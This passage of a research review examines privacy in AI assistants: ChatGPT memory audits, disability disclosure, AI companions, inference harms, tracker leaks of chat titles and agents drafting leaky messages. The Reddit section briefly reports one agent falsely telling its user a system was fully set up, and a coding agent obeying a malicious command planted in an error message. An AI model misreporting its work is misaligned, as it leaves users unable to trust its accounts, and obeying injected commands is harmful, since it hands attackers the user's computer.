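Mac Aonghusa and Leith also describe two earlier studies of users' reactions. Panjwani and colleagues found that people slightly preferred personalised search results, but most were content to give up personalisation for sensitive searches once the researchers had fully explained the privacy risks. Agarwal and colleagues found that people worried more about seeing suggestive or embarrassing content than about tracking. This would make sense if they were worried about other people seeing the content, because anyone looking at the screen can see an advertisement for a debt adviser.

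### What ChatGPT stores

Assistant memory is easier to study than most profiling because ChatGPT's older memory system kept short written notes that users could export. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT data donated by 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested it under European privacy law. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

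ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues searched the message just before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget", and found them in only 84 cases. This search would miss requests worded differently, such as "call me Sam from now on", so the true figure may be a little lower. It is unlikely to be far off, because *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* used a multilingual list of phrases and allowed for typing errors, and still found that 95% of entries were automatic. That audit covered 7,051 entries from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

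Automatic entries aren't necessarily unwelcome. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT might save useful details unprompted, but was trained not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues found stored health information for 35% of participants. This must mean 35% of the 65 people with any entries, or about 23 people, because the same analysis found personal data for 91% of participants, and 91% of all 80 would be more people than had entries. Some of the 23 may have asked ChatGPT to save the information. The labels are also rough, because they came from an AI model that agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

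About half of the entries recorded something about the user's state of mind, usually a wish or a goal, but sometimes a feeling such as loneliness or a fear of failure. Most entries were accurate. A second AI check found that 77% matched what the user had said more or less directly, and another 14% followed logically from it. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that the checking model couldn't access. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same reasoning could turn a question about a friend's illness into a note about the user's health.

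*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* argues that memory makes health information riskier than the original chats do. Its data only partly support this. Health information appeared in 41% of memory entries and 21% of conversations. But most of those memory entries contained background details such as age or occupation, and more than half were rated "no risk". High-risk material made up 3.6% of both memories and conversations.

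The individual entries show the problem more clearly than the averages do. Some record a temporary symptom as lasting, so a question about a cough becomes a note that the user has a persistent cough. Others combine details that identify a person. One describes a 52-year-old who runs a family farm and attends a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression (the researchers replaced the identifying details with invented ones). In a small town, neighbours could probably recognise the person from that description.

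OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's memory system. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that draws on many conversations to keep its picture of the user up to date. It can change "you're going to Singapore in July" to "you went to Singapore" after the trip, and might likewise stop treating an old cough as current. Users can read and correct a summary, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that they can also see which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer.

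OpenAI illustrates the feature with camera equipment, hotel preferences and vegetarian meals. Few people would object to those examples. The two audits examined the older notes, so they can't show how the new system handles information about depression or debt.

### Telling an assistant about a disability

Interviews can show how people feel about being remembered, which audits don't. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, many of them experienced with technology. They included blind people, wheelchair users, and people with hearing loss or chronic illness. The interviewer uses a wheelchair and told participants so, which probably made them more open but may also have influenced their answers.

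Half of the participants first described giving the assistant an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One asks ChatGPT for wheelchair-accessible outings but has never named their condition, because it never seemed necessary. They take the same approach with their employer. But the assistant may infer what a user hasn't said. A participant who makes media about blindness doesn't recall telling ChatGPT that they are blind, and thinks it picked this up from the transcripts they gave it.

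Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, mainly because it wouldn't judge them. Drivers had canceled rides on one of them after learning that their passenger was blind. Three others were more guarded with assistants than with people they trusted, because they were thinking about the company that stores the conversation.

Taheri and colleagues conclude that the two groups shared the same norms but applied them to different recipients. They cite a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that is consistent with this conclusion. In the survey, 60% of respondents preferred an AI tool to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI tool if a technology company would receive the images.

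Users can also switch from one view to the other. One participant described their disability in an assistant's settings to avoid explaining it repeatedly. When the company behind one of their assistants quickly rejected them for an internship, they wondered whether it had looked at their chats. Nothing suggests that it had, but disclosing their disability now seemed like a mistake to them.

Seven of the 12 participants welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability or other facts about their body. This matters especially to people who type slowly, because they don't have to repeat their access needs. But stored facts also turned up where they didn't belong. One participant had mentioned that caregivers help in the morning. Whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. When the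 same person asked about dinner with a friend, the assistant said the restaurant didn't suit their diet, which they had discussed with a separate nutrition persona. Another participant does research for clients, and the assistant recorded a client's details as the participant's own.

Two participants said they would accept a reminder of something they had told the assistant if it was relevant to what they were doing. One of them also wanted the assistant to say where the fact came from and why it was bringing it up. A "remember this" button on each message appealed to few people, partly because relevance is hard to specify in advance. Four of the eight participants who discussed the button said no to it.

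Most of these complaints were about annoyance rather than injury. The participant with the bottle-cap reminders said such lapses mainly wasted their time, and now scrolls past them.

### AI partners

For people in romantic relationships with an AI, memory is part of the relationship. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had been in such relationships, on services ranging from ChatGPT to the companion app Nomi.ai. Several others declined to take part after consulting their AI partners.

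Participants became less guarded with their AI partners as intimacy grew. They felt that the partners negotiated with them over what to share and sometimes encouraged them to reveal personal details. We should be cautious about treating everything users tell a companion as freely volunteered, because the company that designs the companion also receives the information the companion draws out.

Users sometimes remember the company behind an AI companion. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), one user was sure that the provider kept a copy of the conversations. Another saw ChatGPT as an intelligent box for information and was more careful with it than with their companion. Many users shared more over time, partly because the companion remembered earlier conversations.

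For these users, losing the data can be worse than having a company keep it. Eleven of Ma's 17 participants stressed the importance of preserving the memory of the relationship, and many saved screenshots or exported their chats. One moved his partner to another platform but kept the old conversations because he felt they were still part of her. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), an AI agent's memory lapses led one participant to stop trying to build a relationship with it and use it for speaking practice instead. Automatically deleting sensitive conversations after a month would protect these people's privacy but destroy something they value.

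Some of Ma's participants feared others might see their conversations or that the platform was monitoring them. They concealed names and kept the AI partner separate from the rest of their digital lives. One woman owns custom-made wedding rings engraved with words her AI partner chose, and she avoids wearing them when her husband is home. She presumably wouldn't mind her AI partner remembering the engraving, but a family assistant that mentioned it could end her marriage.

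### Harm by combination

An assistant with memory can also infer things that nobody told it. Suppose a woman asks an assistant in January to recommend an alcohol-free wine. In February she tells the same assistant to keep her Tuesday evenings free, and in March she mentions that she is proud of reaching ninety days. Each fact alone could have many explanations, but together they suggest that she is recovering from alcohol addiction.

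Bayes' rule shows how weak clues add up. It starts with the odds before any clues and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each one, which is how much more common the clue is among people in recovery than among everyone else:

odds after the clues = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

In an invented example that shows the pattern, 2% of users are in recovery, so the starting odds are 1 to 49. The example also assumes that asking about alcohol-free wine and keeping Tuesdays free are each five times as common among these users as among others, and that mentioning ninety days is 12 times as common.

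| What the assistant knows | Odds of recovery | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Only the wine | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| Only the Tuesdays | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| Only the ninety days | 12 to 49 | 20% |
| All three | 300 to 49 | 86% |

No single fact makes recovery likely, but all three together do. If she deletes the ninety days from memory, the probability falls to 34%. She has little reason to do so, because a list of stored facts doesn't show what they imply together.

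The calculation assumes that the clues are independent within each group. But someone on a ninety-day health kick might also have given up wine, so 86% is probably too high. An assistant that ignored this could be confidently wrong, and a false rumour about addiction can be as damaging as a true one.

Nobody has been harmed yet. Then she asks the assistant to write to a colleague who is organising a team dinner, and it says she can come any night except Tuesday and would like somewhere with good alcohol-free drinks. Both details are reasonable to share with the organiser, but a colleague who knows something about recovery groups may guess that she attends one on Tuesdays.

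In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem "compositional privacy harm" when it meets three conditions: each step is lawful by itself, the harm would not have happened without every step, and the whole chain takes information outside the norms of the setting where the person shared it and has a real effect on them. The dinner message would qualify if, for example, she missed out on a promotion because of the colleague's guess.

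Their own example is about a cancer survivor whose national law lets them keep an old diagnosis from insurers:

1. The survivor turns on a chatbot's memory and talks to it about their fear that the cancer will return.
2. Later they ask the same chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. Drawing on its memory, it writes answers that leave out the diagnosis but bring up a career break for health reasons and routine check-ups at a hospital.
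3. The survivor submits the form, and the insurer's software rates them as a higher risk.

The insurer never learns the diagnosis, but the survivor loses much of the protection the law was supposed to give. Someone reviewing the chatbot's memory, the draft or the insurer's software alone might find nothing wrong.

The case is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. The survivor could have read the answers and changed them, but only if they had realised what routine hospital check-ups suggest to an insurer. People ask for help with forms partly because they don't know such things.

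### Helpful or a betrayal?

The same inference can please or appal the same person. If the woman in recovery asks where to celebrate her birthday, she may be grateful when the assistant suggests a restaurant with good alcohol-free drinks. She would probably feel very differently about an advertisement for a rehabilitation clinic.

The fact's sensitivity can't explain this, because the fact is the same. People do care about sensitivity, but it affects how much is at stake more than whether they object. One of Taheri's participants didn't mind an assistant remembering skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health", and another wanted nothing medical saved. But seven of the 12 participants welcomed being remembered in connection with a disability or their body, and one of the most persistent irritations was about a bottle cap.

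The evidence on visibility is also mixed. All five of Taheri's participants who discussed a record of what the assistant stores, or of where its answers come from, liked the idea, and people who answered the EU consultation complained that recommendations were mysterious. Yet the bottle-cap reminder is visible every time, and the embarrassing advertisements in Agarwal's study bothered people because they could see them. Openness lets users catch mistakes and object, but it doesn't make a bad use of information acceptable. As with the older adults who used voice assistants, a lack of complaints may also reflect a lack of knowledge. For example, one of Taheri's participants learned during the interview that assistants have memory.

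Users' reactions are better explained by whose purpose the inference serves. That distinguishes the restaurant from the clinic's advertisement, and it fits Ghori's participant who trusted subscription services more than those funded by advertising. Data can also serve people other than the user or the company. Five of Taheri's participants were more comfortable with further use of their data if it wasn't tied to their identity and served a collective purpose, such as research. But a helpful purpose isn't enough to make an inference acceptable, since the dietary warning was presumably meant to help.

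That warning seems to involve information moving from one part of life to another, which is the kind of flow we would look for under contextual integrity. But people don't object to every such flow. One of Taheri's participants wanted ChatGPT to remember everything, as long as nobody else could get into the account. The dietary warning and the bottle cap bothered people because the information was irrelevant to the task. Much more is at stake when the flow also involves another party, such as a husband or an insurer.

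It therefore helps to ask whether an inference or a memory is relevant to what the user is trying to do, and who else learns of it or profits from it. In these interviews, irrelevance alone mostly caused irritation. Suspicion and resentment were more common when people thought about a company using their words for its own ends. This fits the experiments in which people condemned a coworker for repeating what he had overheard. But none of these interviews measured moral judgement, and people who felt seriously betrayed by an assistant may have stopped using it and never seen the recruitment notice.

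One of Taheri's participants, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, doesn't fit this pattern. They had asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit someone who needs gentle feedback, and it told them, in effect, to get better at taking criticism. They now use it without an account so that it can't build up a picture of them and judge who they are. They wouldn't want to hear such a judgement even if it were relevant, openly stated and seen by nobody else.

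## Users' complaints compared with what devices and services send

People who give up an assistant because it upset them are hard to recruit for interviews, but some leave a review or post on Reddit. They choose the topic and the words, which makes their complaints useful evidence of what bothers people. The complaints are weaker evidence of what an assistant does with data, because users can only report what they noticed, heard about or guessed. Researchers who record what devices and websites send can check some of these guesses, and they have also found data flows that users had almost no chance of noticing.

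### Reviews of smart speakers

Fruchter and Liccardi (2018), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards Privacy and Security in Home Assistants*, collected 109,536 reviews of five Amazon and Google speakers from four American shopping sites. Verified buyers wrote the reviews between November 2014 and January 2018. The researchers searched for 53 words and phrases related to privacy or security, such as "creepy", "hack" and "third party", and found at least one in 2,237 reviews (2.04%).

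They treat this as an upper limit because such a broad list also matches irrelevant reviews. For example, it includes "track", which a buyer might use about a song. But it doesn't include "listen" or "record", so it would miss a review that said only that the speaker listens to everything. A second method, which groups words that tend to occur together, found a privacy or security topic in 5.39% of reviews, though it couldn't separate digital security from physical security. By either method, most reviews were about something other than privacy or security.

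The Echo Show was the only model with a camera and a screen, and 6.1% of its reviews contained one of the words, more than twice the share for any other model. Over 100 of its reviews discussed the camera, video calls or "Drop In", a feature that lets approved contacts connect without waiting for an answer.

Fruchter and Liccardi describe three themes in the reviews that raised concerns:

| Theme | Number of reviews | What reviewers wrote |
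|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 214 | Amazon doesn't say what the speaker picks up and sends, or the app copied all their phone contacts |
| "Creepy" behaviour | 134 | The speaker might overhear private conversations or pass them on (55 reviews called it a spy) |
| Crossing a personal privacy threshold | No separate count | Something specific happened that went too far |

The figure of 894 that the paper gives next to the third theme is the number of reviews with more than one of the search words, not the number of violations. Such stories were especially common in those reviews. Even the first theme appears in only about one review in 500.

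One reviewer unplugged the speaker after hearing a recording of their son talking. Others found the device creepy but still recommended it, and one called it "creepy but amazingly priceless". Ninety-nine reviews with a positive tone mentioned creepiness or a privacy threshold. Someone who thought the speaker was doing something seriously wrong would presumably not recommend it, so "creepy" in a review often seems to mean only discomfort.

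### Reddit posts about AI

Reddit users have more room to explain themselves, and they don't have to own a particular product. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, had an AI model read 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It picked out about 575,000 that described harm from AI or serious distress about it, and it labelled 73,815 of these as being about privacy. The model built its categories from the posts themselves and divided the privacy posts into four groups. (The researchers paraphrased the examples so that nobody could trace them.)

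| Category | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal information | 36,045 | Someone who used a chatbot as a therapist has deleted everything but is terrified that the chats will leak |
| Surveillance and tracking | 21,638 | A smart-home device comments on the emotion in its owner's voice |
| Training on people's data without consent | 8,091 | An email provider turned on AI training by default, and a customer of 20 years plans to leave |
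| Leaks of company data or code | 6,896 | A junior developer pasted over 200 customer records into a chatbot |

The other 1,145 privacy posts fit none of the four groups. Many of the posts describe fears rather than something that happened. Some aren't about assistants; one is from a person who quit a job on the first day after learning that AI monitored the staff. So we can't use the 73,815 posts to count how many people an assistant has wronged.

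The automated labels also contain errors. To check the filter, the researchers read 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Only 35 of the accepted posts were about AI harm, a precision of 0.70. One of the rejected posts was also about AI harm, so the filter had caught 35 of the 36 harm posts in the sample, a recall of 0.97.

That recall figure is probably too high. The filter rejected about 5.2 million posts. If one in every 50 of those was a harm post, the filter missed roughly 100,000 of them, and its recall over the whole collection was about 0.80. This estimate rests on a single wrongly rejected post, so the true recall could be much higher or lower.

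In another check, two researchers found that 89.2% of the category labels on 60 posts were right, although they initially agreed with each other only 71.7% of the time. It seems safe to conclude that tens of thousands of these posts were about privacy, but not to conclude much else.

Posts about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, when tools such as OpenClaw began to carry out tasks on people's computers. The model classified these posts mainly under runaway agents, failed tool use and security, so the privacy count omits many of them. Users often complained that they couldn't tell what an agent had done. In one case, a coding agent tried to fix an error by running a malicious command contained in the error message, which gave a hacker access to the user's computer. In another, an agent repeatedly told its user that a system was fully set up when part of it didn't exist. Users who can't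 trust an agent's account of its work will often learn about a leak from the consequences, as Matt Robb did when a buyer appeared outside his house.

### Valid, resolved and mistaken concerns

In an earlier study, *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) tried to establish which complaints were true. They analysed about 2.5 million posts and comments written in the Reddit community r/ChatGPT between December 2022 and July 2024. Their software classified 30,240 of these (1.2%) as about security or privacy. Of those, 43.7% concerned what data the services collect, and 22.5% concerned what the companies do with it, including training models and sharing it with third parties.

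The researchers then compared the concerns with privacy policies, product documentation and earlier studies, and sorted them into three groups.

Some concerns were still valid. For example, ChatGPT used conversations for training unless the user opted out, and models can memorise personal details from their training data and repeat them to someone else.

OpenAI had resolved other complaints. In March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged and fixed it. Users had also complained that they couldn't keep their chats from being used for training without losing their chat history, and OpenAI later separated the two settings.

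A third group of concerns was mistaken. Some people thought ChatGPT was reading their phone's GPS because it had guessed their town, but Ali and colleagues found nothing to support this. Others suspected OpenAI of withholding features from people who refused to let their data be used for training, but the researchers found no difference between accounts that allowed training and accounts that didn't.

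This sorting relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. A privacy policy can show what a company claims the right to do, but it is poor evidence that the company does nothing else.

Some of the mistaken users may also have been partly right. An IP address usually reveals roughly where someone is, so a service can guess a user's town without GPS. A user who never mentioned the town may still object to the guess, and explaining how the service made it doesn't answer that objection.

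### Romantic chatbots

For *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) searched 79 Reddit communities for words such as "privacy", "trackers" and "delete account". They collected 2,909 posts from the year up to November 2025, then removed the irrelevant ones. They found four patterns of concern that follow the course of a relationship with a chatbot, but they don't report how common each concern was.

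The first concern arises at sign-up, when a service asks for more than people think it needs. One user couldn't believe that a company wanted an identity document or a selfie from someone who only wanted to talk to imaginary characters. Another refused to link an email account because a companion "doesn't need access to everything in my email account", but said a request from a digital assistant would be different. Contextual integrity predicts something close to this, since the user judges the same flow by the recipient's role.

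The second pattern develops as the chats become more intimate and users start to see them as a diary. One person asked their companion to delete what it had stored about a traumatic experience, found its reply unsympathetic, and deleted the account. The third is confusion about what the service does with the chats. Users tried to work out whether a half-shaded or fully shaded shield icon meant that a chat would not be used for training. The last arises when users try to leave. One user cleared and archived a chat and turned off its messages, but on most days still got bot notifications prompting them to resume the conversation.

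Outsiders can easily check this last complaint because the notification appears on a screen. Most of the other complaints concern what happens to data after it leaves the device.

### Recordings that nobody asked for

Reviewers' fear that a speaker records them uninvited can be tested in a laboratory. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television to seven smart speakers with assistants from Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft. A camera recorded the lights that come on when a speaker activates, and a wireless access point recorded the network traffic. The researchers excluded every case in which a character said the wake word. They ran the experiment in both Boston and London.

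Researchers found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly, but every programme activated at least one speaker by accident. The two most easily triggered, a Microsoft speaker and an older Echo Dot set to answer to "Echo", averaged 0.40 accidental activations an hour, and Apple's HomePod averaged 0.38. The highest rate for one device and one programme was 0.95 an hour, for a Google Home Mini exposed to *The West Wing*. "I'm sorry" could activate a HomePod, and "pickle" could activate an Echo.

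At 0.40 accidental activations an hour, a household with four hours of talk or television a day would have nearly 600 a year. This is a rough estimate, because real families may pause more than characters in scripted shows, and newer speakers may perform better. Most activations were short, but on the HomePod half lasted at least four seconds and one in ten lasted at least ten, long enough to capture a sentence or two about somebody's health.

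When a speaker lit up, it nearly always sent audio to the company's servers. Amazon and Google showed owners a list of these recordings, which matched the researchers' measurements. Apple and Microsoft offered no such list. An Echo owner could find a recording of her son and write an angry review, while a HomePod owner would probably never know that a similar recording had been made. The number of complaints about a device therefore depends partly on how much its maker reveals.

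A line of dialogue that activated a speaker by accident usually did so in fewer than a quarter of repeated tests. Someone who tried to reproduce the problem for a sceptical relative would often fail, and might decide they had imagined it.

### Chat titles that reach trackers

Chatbots on the web have a different problem, which comes from the trackers that ordinary websites use. A tracker is code from another company, such as Google or Meta, that a website's owner adds to count visits or see whether an advertisement worked. It typically sends the page's address and title to the company that made it, which on a news site reveals which article someone is reading.

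On a chatbot's site, the title can reveal what someone asked. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, explain how this works:

1. A user signs up, and the tracker's code reads the email address from the form.
2. The user asks the chatbot to recommend a dentist in a particular neighbourhood.
3. The chatbot gives the conversation a title that summarises the question, and the site uses it as the title of the page.
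4. The tracker's code reads the title as it would read a headline, and sends it off together with a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser.
5. The tracker company can now link the question to the email address.

Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. The sample included 17 specialised services for health, law and education. Some health chatbots passed on a test message about feeling anxious and sleeping badly, and some legal ones passed on a question about immigration status. AI Lawyer sent the conversation title and the user's email to Meta in a single request, and did the same with ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

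Of the 21 sites that leaked titles, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and in 15 cases the same company received both the title and the address. Many sites first converted the address into a scrambled code called a hash. This protects users less than it seems to, because a company that already knows the address can compute the same hash and match the two.

Two other studies tested overlapping sets of services. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, tested nine well-known services on the web and the Android apps of eight of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, lists the nine as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI, and dates Oliveira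 and Sanchez's manuscript to 16 September 2026.

| Study | Services | What reached other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 | Links or ID numbers of chats from 15, and readable text of the conversation from three |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 | Chat titles from 21, and exact prompts from nine |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 9 websites, 8 apps | Chat links, titles, prompts or screenshots from six websites and three apps |

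The three chatbots that sent readable text in Jazlan's test used Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a website's owner replay what visitors saw. Clarity received parts of the chatbot's answers as well as the question.

A link to a chat is usually harmless if only the user can open it, but Oliveira and colleagues found that several providers let anyone with the link read the whole conversation. IMDEA Networks, the institute where most of the team work, names Grok and Perplexity in *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* as services that sent such links to trackers. The researchers had no evidence that a tracker company ever opened one of these links.

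Attempts to refuse tracking had mixed success. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active in Oliveira's tests. An active service doesn't necessarily receive anything from the chat, so this figure doesn't measure how many leaks continued. Private chat modes worked better, and Jazlan and colleagues found that they substantially reduced third-party tracking.

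Some transfers to other companies have a legitimate purpose. In Jazlan's test, the chatbot Genspark sent the full question to Google Maps, which needed a search term to show nearby shops. That is much easier to defend than sending the question to an advertiser, although Google might also link the search to the user's account.

These studies probably miss some flows because, like the study of Alexa's traffic, they can't detect data that a company sends from its own servers. They also focus on third parties, which makes a chatbot owned by an advertising company look more private than it may be. Jazlan and colleagues found that Gemini contacted no third parties but did send page titles to Google Analytics, which Google also owns.

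The results also date quickly. When Bekos and colleagues returned to ChatGPT and Grok for a follow-up experiment, both had removed the trackers.

Bekos and colleagues think the trackers capture conversations inadvertently, because the trackers' makers designed them for pages with ordinary titles. If so, the capture matches neither the accidental overhearing nor the deliberate snooping in the psychology experiments. Perhaps nobody set out to learn about a user's insomnia, but the owner of a health chatbot chose to put an advertising company's code on a page where people describe their symptoms, and could have checked what the code sent.

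### Lawsuits over voice recordings

Traffic measurements stop at the company's servers, but regulators and courts can demand documents about what happens inside. Three American cases concerned voice assistants.

In *United States v. Amazon.com* (2023), the Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, and that even when a parent did ask, it failed to delete all the transcripts. It also alleged that Amazon kept location data that users had asked it to delete. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a $25 million penalty and delete inactive child accounts.

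The other two cases, *Lopez v. Apple* and *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*, were class actions that began in 2019, after journalists reported that contractors were listening to recordings. The users who sued alleged that Siri and Google Assistant had recorded them without a wake word, that the companies had shared these recordings, and that some of the recordings had influenced the advertisements they saw.

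Both companies admitted that people reviewed some recordings, and each put the share at around 0.2% or less. Apple apologised and stopped keeping audio for review unless users agreed. Both denied wrongdoing, and Apple said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. At the end of 2024, Apple agreed to settle for $95 million, and in January 2026 Google agreed to settle for $68 million. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether anyone had used accidental recordings for advertising.

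Even the number of people who claim a payment from such a settlement is a poor measure of how many felt wronged, because someone can file for a small sum without having been upset. Bekos and colleagues cite similar class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity, which allege that trackers on the companies' sites passed on what users were discussing.

### Which complaints hold up

| Complaint | Evidence | Verdict |
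|---|---|---|
| My speaker recorded me when I hadn't called it | Dubois and colleagues measured up to 0.40 accidental activations an hour across all programmes, and Apple and Google admitted that people reviewed recordings | Confirmed |
| My speaker records everything | Dubois and colleagues found no evidence of constant recording | Not confirmed |
| I see advertisements for things I said at home | Plaintiffs alleged it, and the companies settled without admitting it | Unresolved |
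| ChatGPT reads my GPS location | Ali and colleagues found nothing to support it | Not confirmed |
| Chatbots pass what I type to advertising companies | Three studies found it on some services in 2026 | Confirmed for those services |
| The company keeps what I delete | Traffic can't show this, but the US government alleged it about Alexa | Unresolved for most services |

Some users were right that data was leaving but wrong about how. Several people on r/ChatGPT said OpenAI sells personal data. The 2026 studies found that chatbot sites pass data to advertising companies, but not that anyone paid for it. Site owners usually add trackers to measure visits or advertisements. The studies also can't show that the people who complained in 2023 were right at the time.

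A wrong explanation can lead users to take the wrong precaution. Someone who believes a speaker records constantly might mute it for private conversations and unmute it to watch television, although television set off the speakers in the laboratory. Someone who worries that OpenAI trains on their chats might turn off training, which has no obvious effect on trackers.

The flows that produced the fewest complaints may be among the most objectionable. In surveys, advertisers were among the least acceptable recipients of personal data, and here they received questions about health and immigration. The posts about tracking that Rowe and colleagues quote concern smart-home devices, monitoring at work and apps that share data with one another. None mentions trackers reading chat titles. Other posts may well mention this, but an ordinary user would have had to inspect the site's network traffic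 to discover it.

Two leaks of chat titles show how much users' complaints depend on what they can see. In March 2023, a ChatGPT bug showed people the titles of strangers' chats. Posts about ChatGPT's security rose sharply, and some users thought hackers had broken into their accounts. The trackers also received chat titles, sometimes with an email address, but users saw nothing on their screens. The comparison is imperfect because people may mind strangers seeing their chat titles more than advertising companies receiving them. Even so, the small number of protests about the second leak is weak evidence that users accept it.

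### What the number of complaints can show

The share of reviews that mention privacy can be far lower than the share of buyers who are uneasy about it. If a third of buyers felt uneasy and one in 20 of them said so in a review, fewer than 2% of reviews would mention privacy. People review a speaker to tell others about its sound or price, and many probably do so in the first few weeks, before they have had a chance to find an unwanted recording.

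Selection bias lowers the figure further. Fruchter and Liccardi counted only verified buyers, which excluded anyone who refused to have a microphone in the house. Non-users can complain on Reddit, but they have little reason to join a community for ChatGPT enthusiasts.

Some people don't complain because they have given up. Ali and colleagues describe a group of resigned users who think they can't stop companies from collecting their data. One wrote that anyone who wants the latest technology has to sell their soul. These users posted about their resignation, but others who feel the same may see no point in posting, so a count of complaints would not distinguish them from people who are content.

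A large number of complaints is also hard to interpret. Rowe's 575,000 posts come from the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm, so we can infer little from their number about Reddit as a whole, and less about the public. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, well educated and American. The 30,240 privacy and security posts on r/ChatGPT came from only 18,851 accounts.

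The number of complaints also rises and falls with the news. Ali and colleagues compared the number of posts before and after 38 events. Concern about sharing data with third parties rose after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, which many users saw as a takeover. The investment may have been a good reason to worry, but nobody had measured any change in where users' data went. Concern about European privacy law rose when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, and some of those posts attacked the law rather than OpenAI.

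People in these discussions disagree with one another. Some users of romantic chatbots refused to upload an identity document, but one replied that they had already handed theirs over more than a dozen times and once more wouldn't matter. On r/ChatGPT, a user said they would give OpenAI all their data if it improved the bot. Automated coding can hide this disagreement because it may count a post that mocks privacy worries as a post about privacy.

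Complaints are more useful for showing why people object. Over 70% of the posts that Rowe and colleagues collected describe harm to the writer, and it is often hard to tell whether they see a moral wrong or a bad deal. One speaker owner who wanted "a smart alarm clock but purchased a SPY" could mean either. A user of a romantic chatbot more clearly saw a moral wrong, writing "It's just wrong" after deleting their account when a new policy let the company train on private role-play. They objected partly because the story was theirs, but also because other people use the chatbot to cope with their emotions.

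## Experiments in which people let an agent share for them

People complain only about leaks they notice. In experiments, people often read a message that an assistant has drafted for them and approve it, including details they call harmful a few minutes later. They do this even though the draft shows everything that will be shared, which should make a leak easy to notice.

### Reviewing an agent's draft

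In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) gave each of 300 Americans one of six tasks, such as updating colleagues on Slack, answering a mother's question about work, or posting on Facebook as a therapist about progress in recovery treatment. Participants wrote a message based on invented personal data. They then saw an agent's message for the same task and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's, or thought both were good. The study did not mention privacy to participants until after they had chosen.

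The researchers had picked agent messages that contained every item on a list of sensitive details, such as the user's money troubles. After participants made their choice, the researchers pointed out these details, said who would receive them and whose privacy was affected, and asked how harmful each disclosure would be. A detail counted as a leak only if that participant rated its disclosure harmful.

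On average, participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the information they considered harmful to share. But 48% of participants preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. The paper reports a leak rate of 55.0% for the final choices, or 38.4% if "both are good" isn't counted as accepting the agent's message.

These two figures are probably too high. The paper sorts all but four participants into six groups:

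| Participants | Message they favoured | Rated any disclosure harmful afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Their own, with privacy among their reasons | Yes |
| 38 | Their own, mostly because it sounded like them | Yes |
| 22 | Their own | No |
| 64 | The agent's, or both | Yes |
| 58 | The agent's, or both | No |
| 29 | Mixed, and their own drafts leaked as much as the agent's | Yes |

The 58 people in the fifth row saw no harm in any of the details, so by the study's definition they leaked nothing. But the total reaches 55.0% only if they are counted as leaking everything. Without them, the rate would be about 36%, still more than double the rate in people's own drafts.

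The 64 people in the fourth row are the most worrying. Their own drafts had disclosed 9.6% of what they later called harmful, but all of them then accepted an agent's message that disclosed all of it. Many praised the message for its detail, and the sensitive facts may have helped make it look thorough.

Only 85 of the 300 participants rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. Luck mostly protected the privacy of the 38 who preferred their own voice, since they might have accepted a message that sounded more like them.

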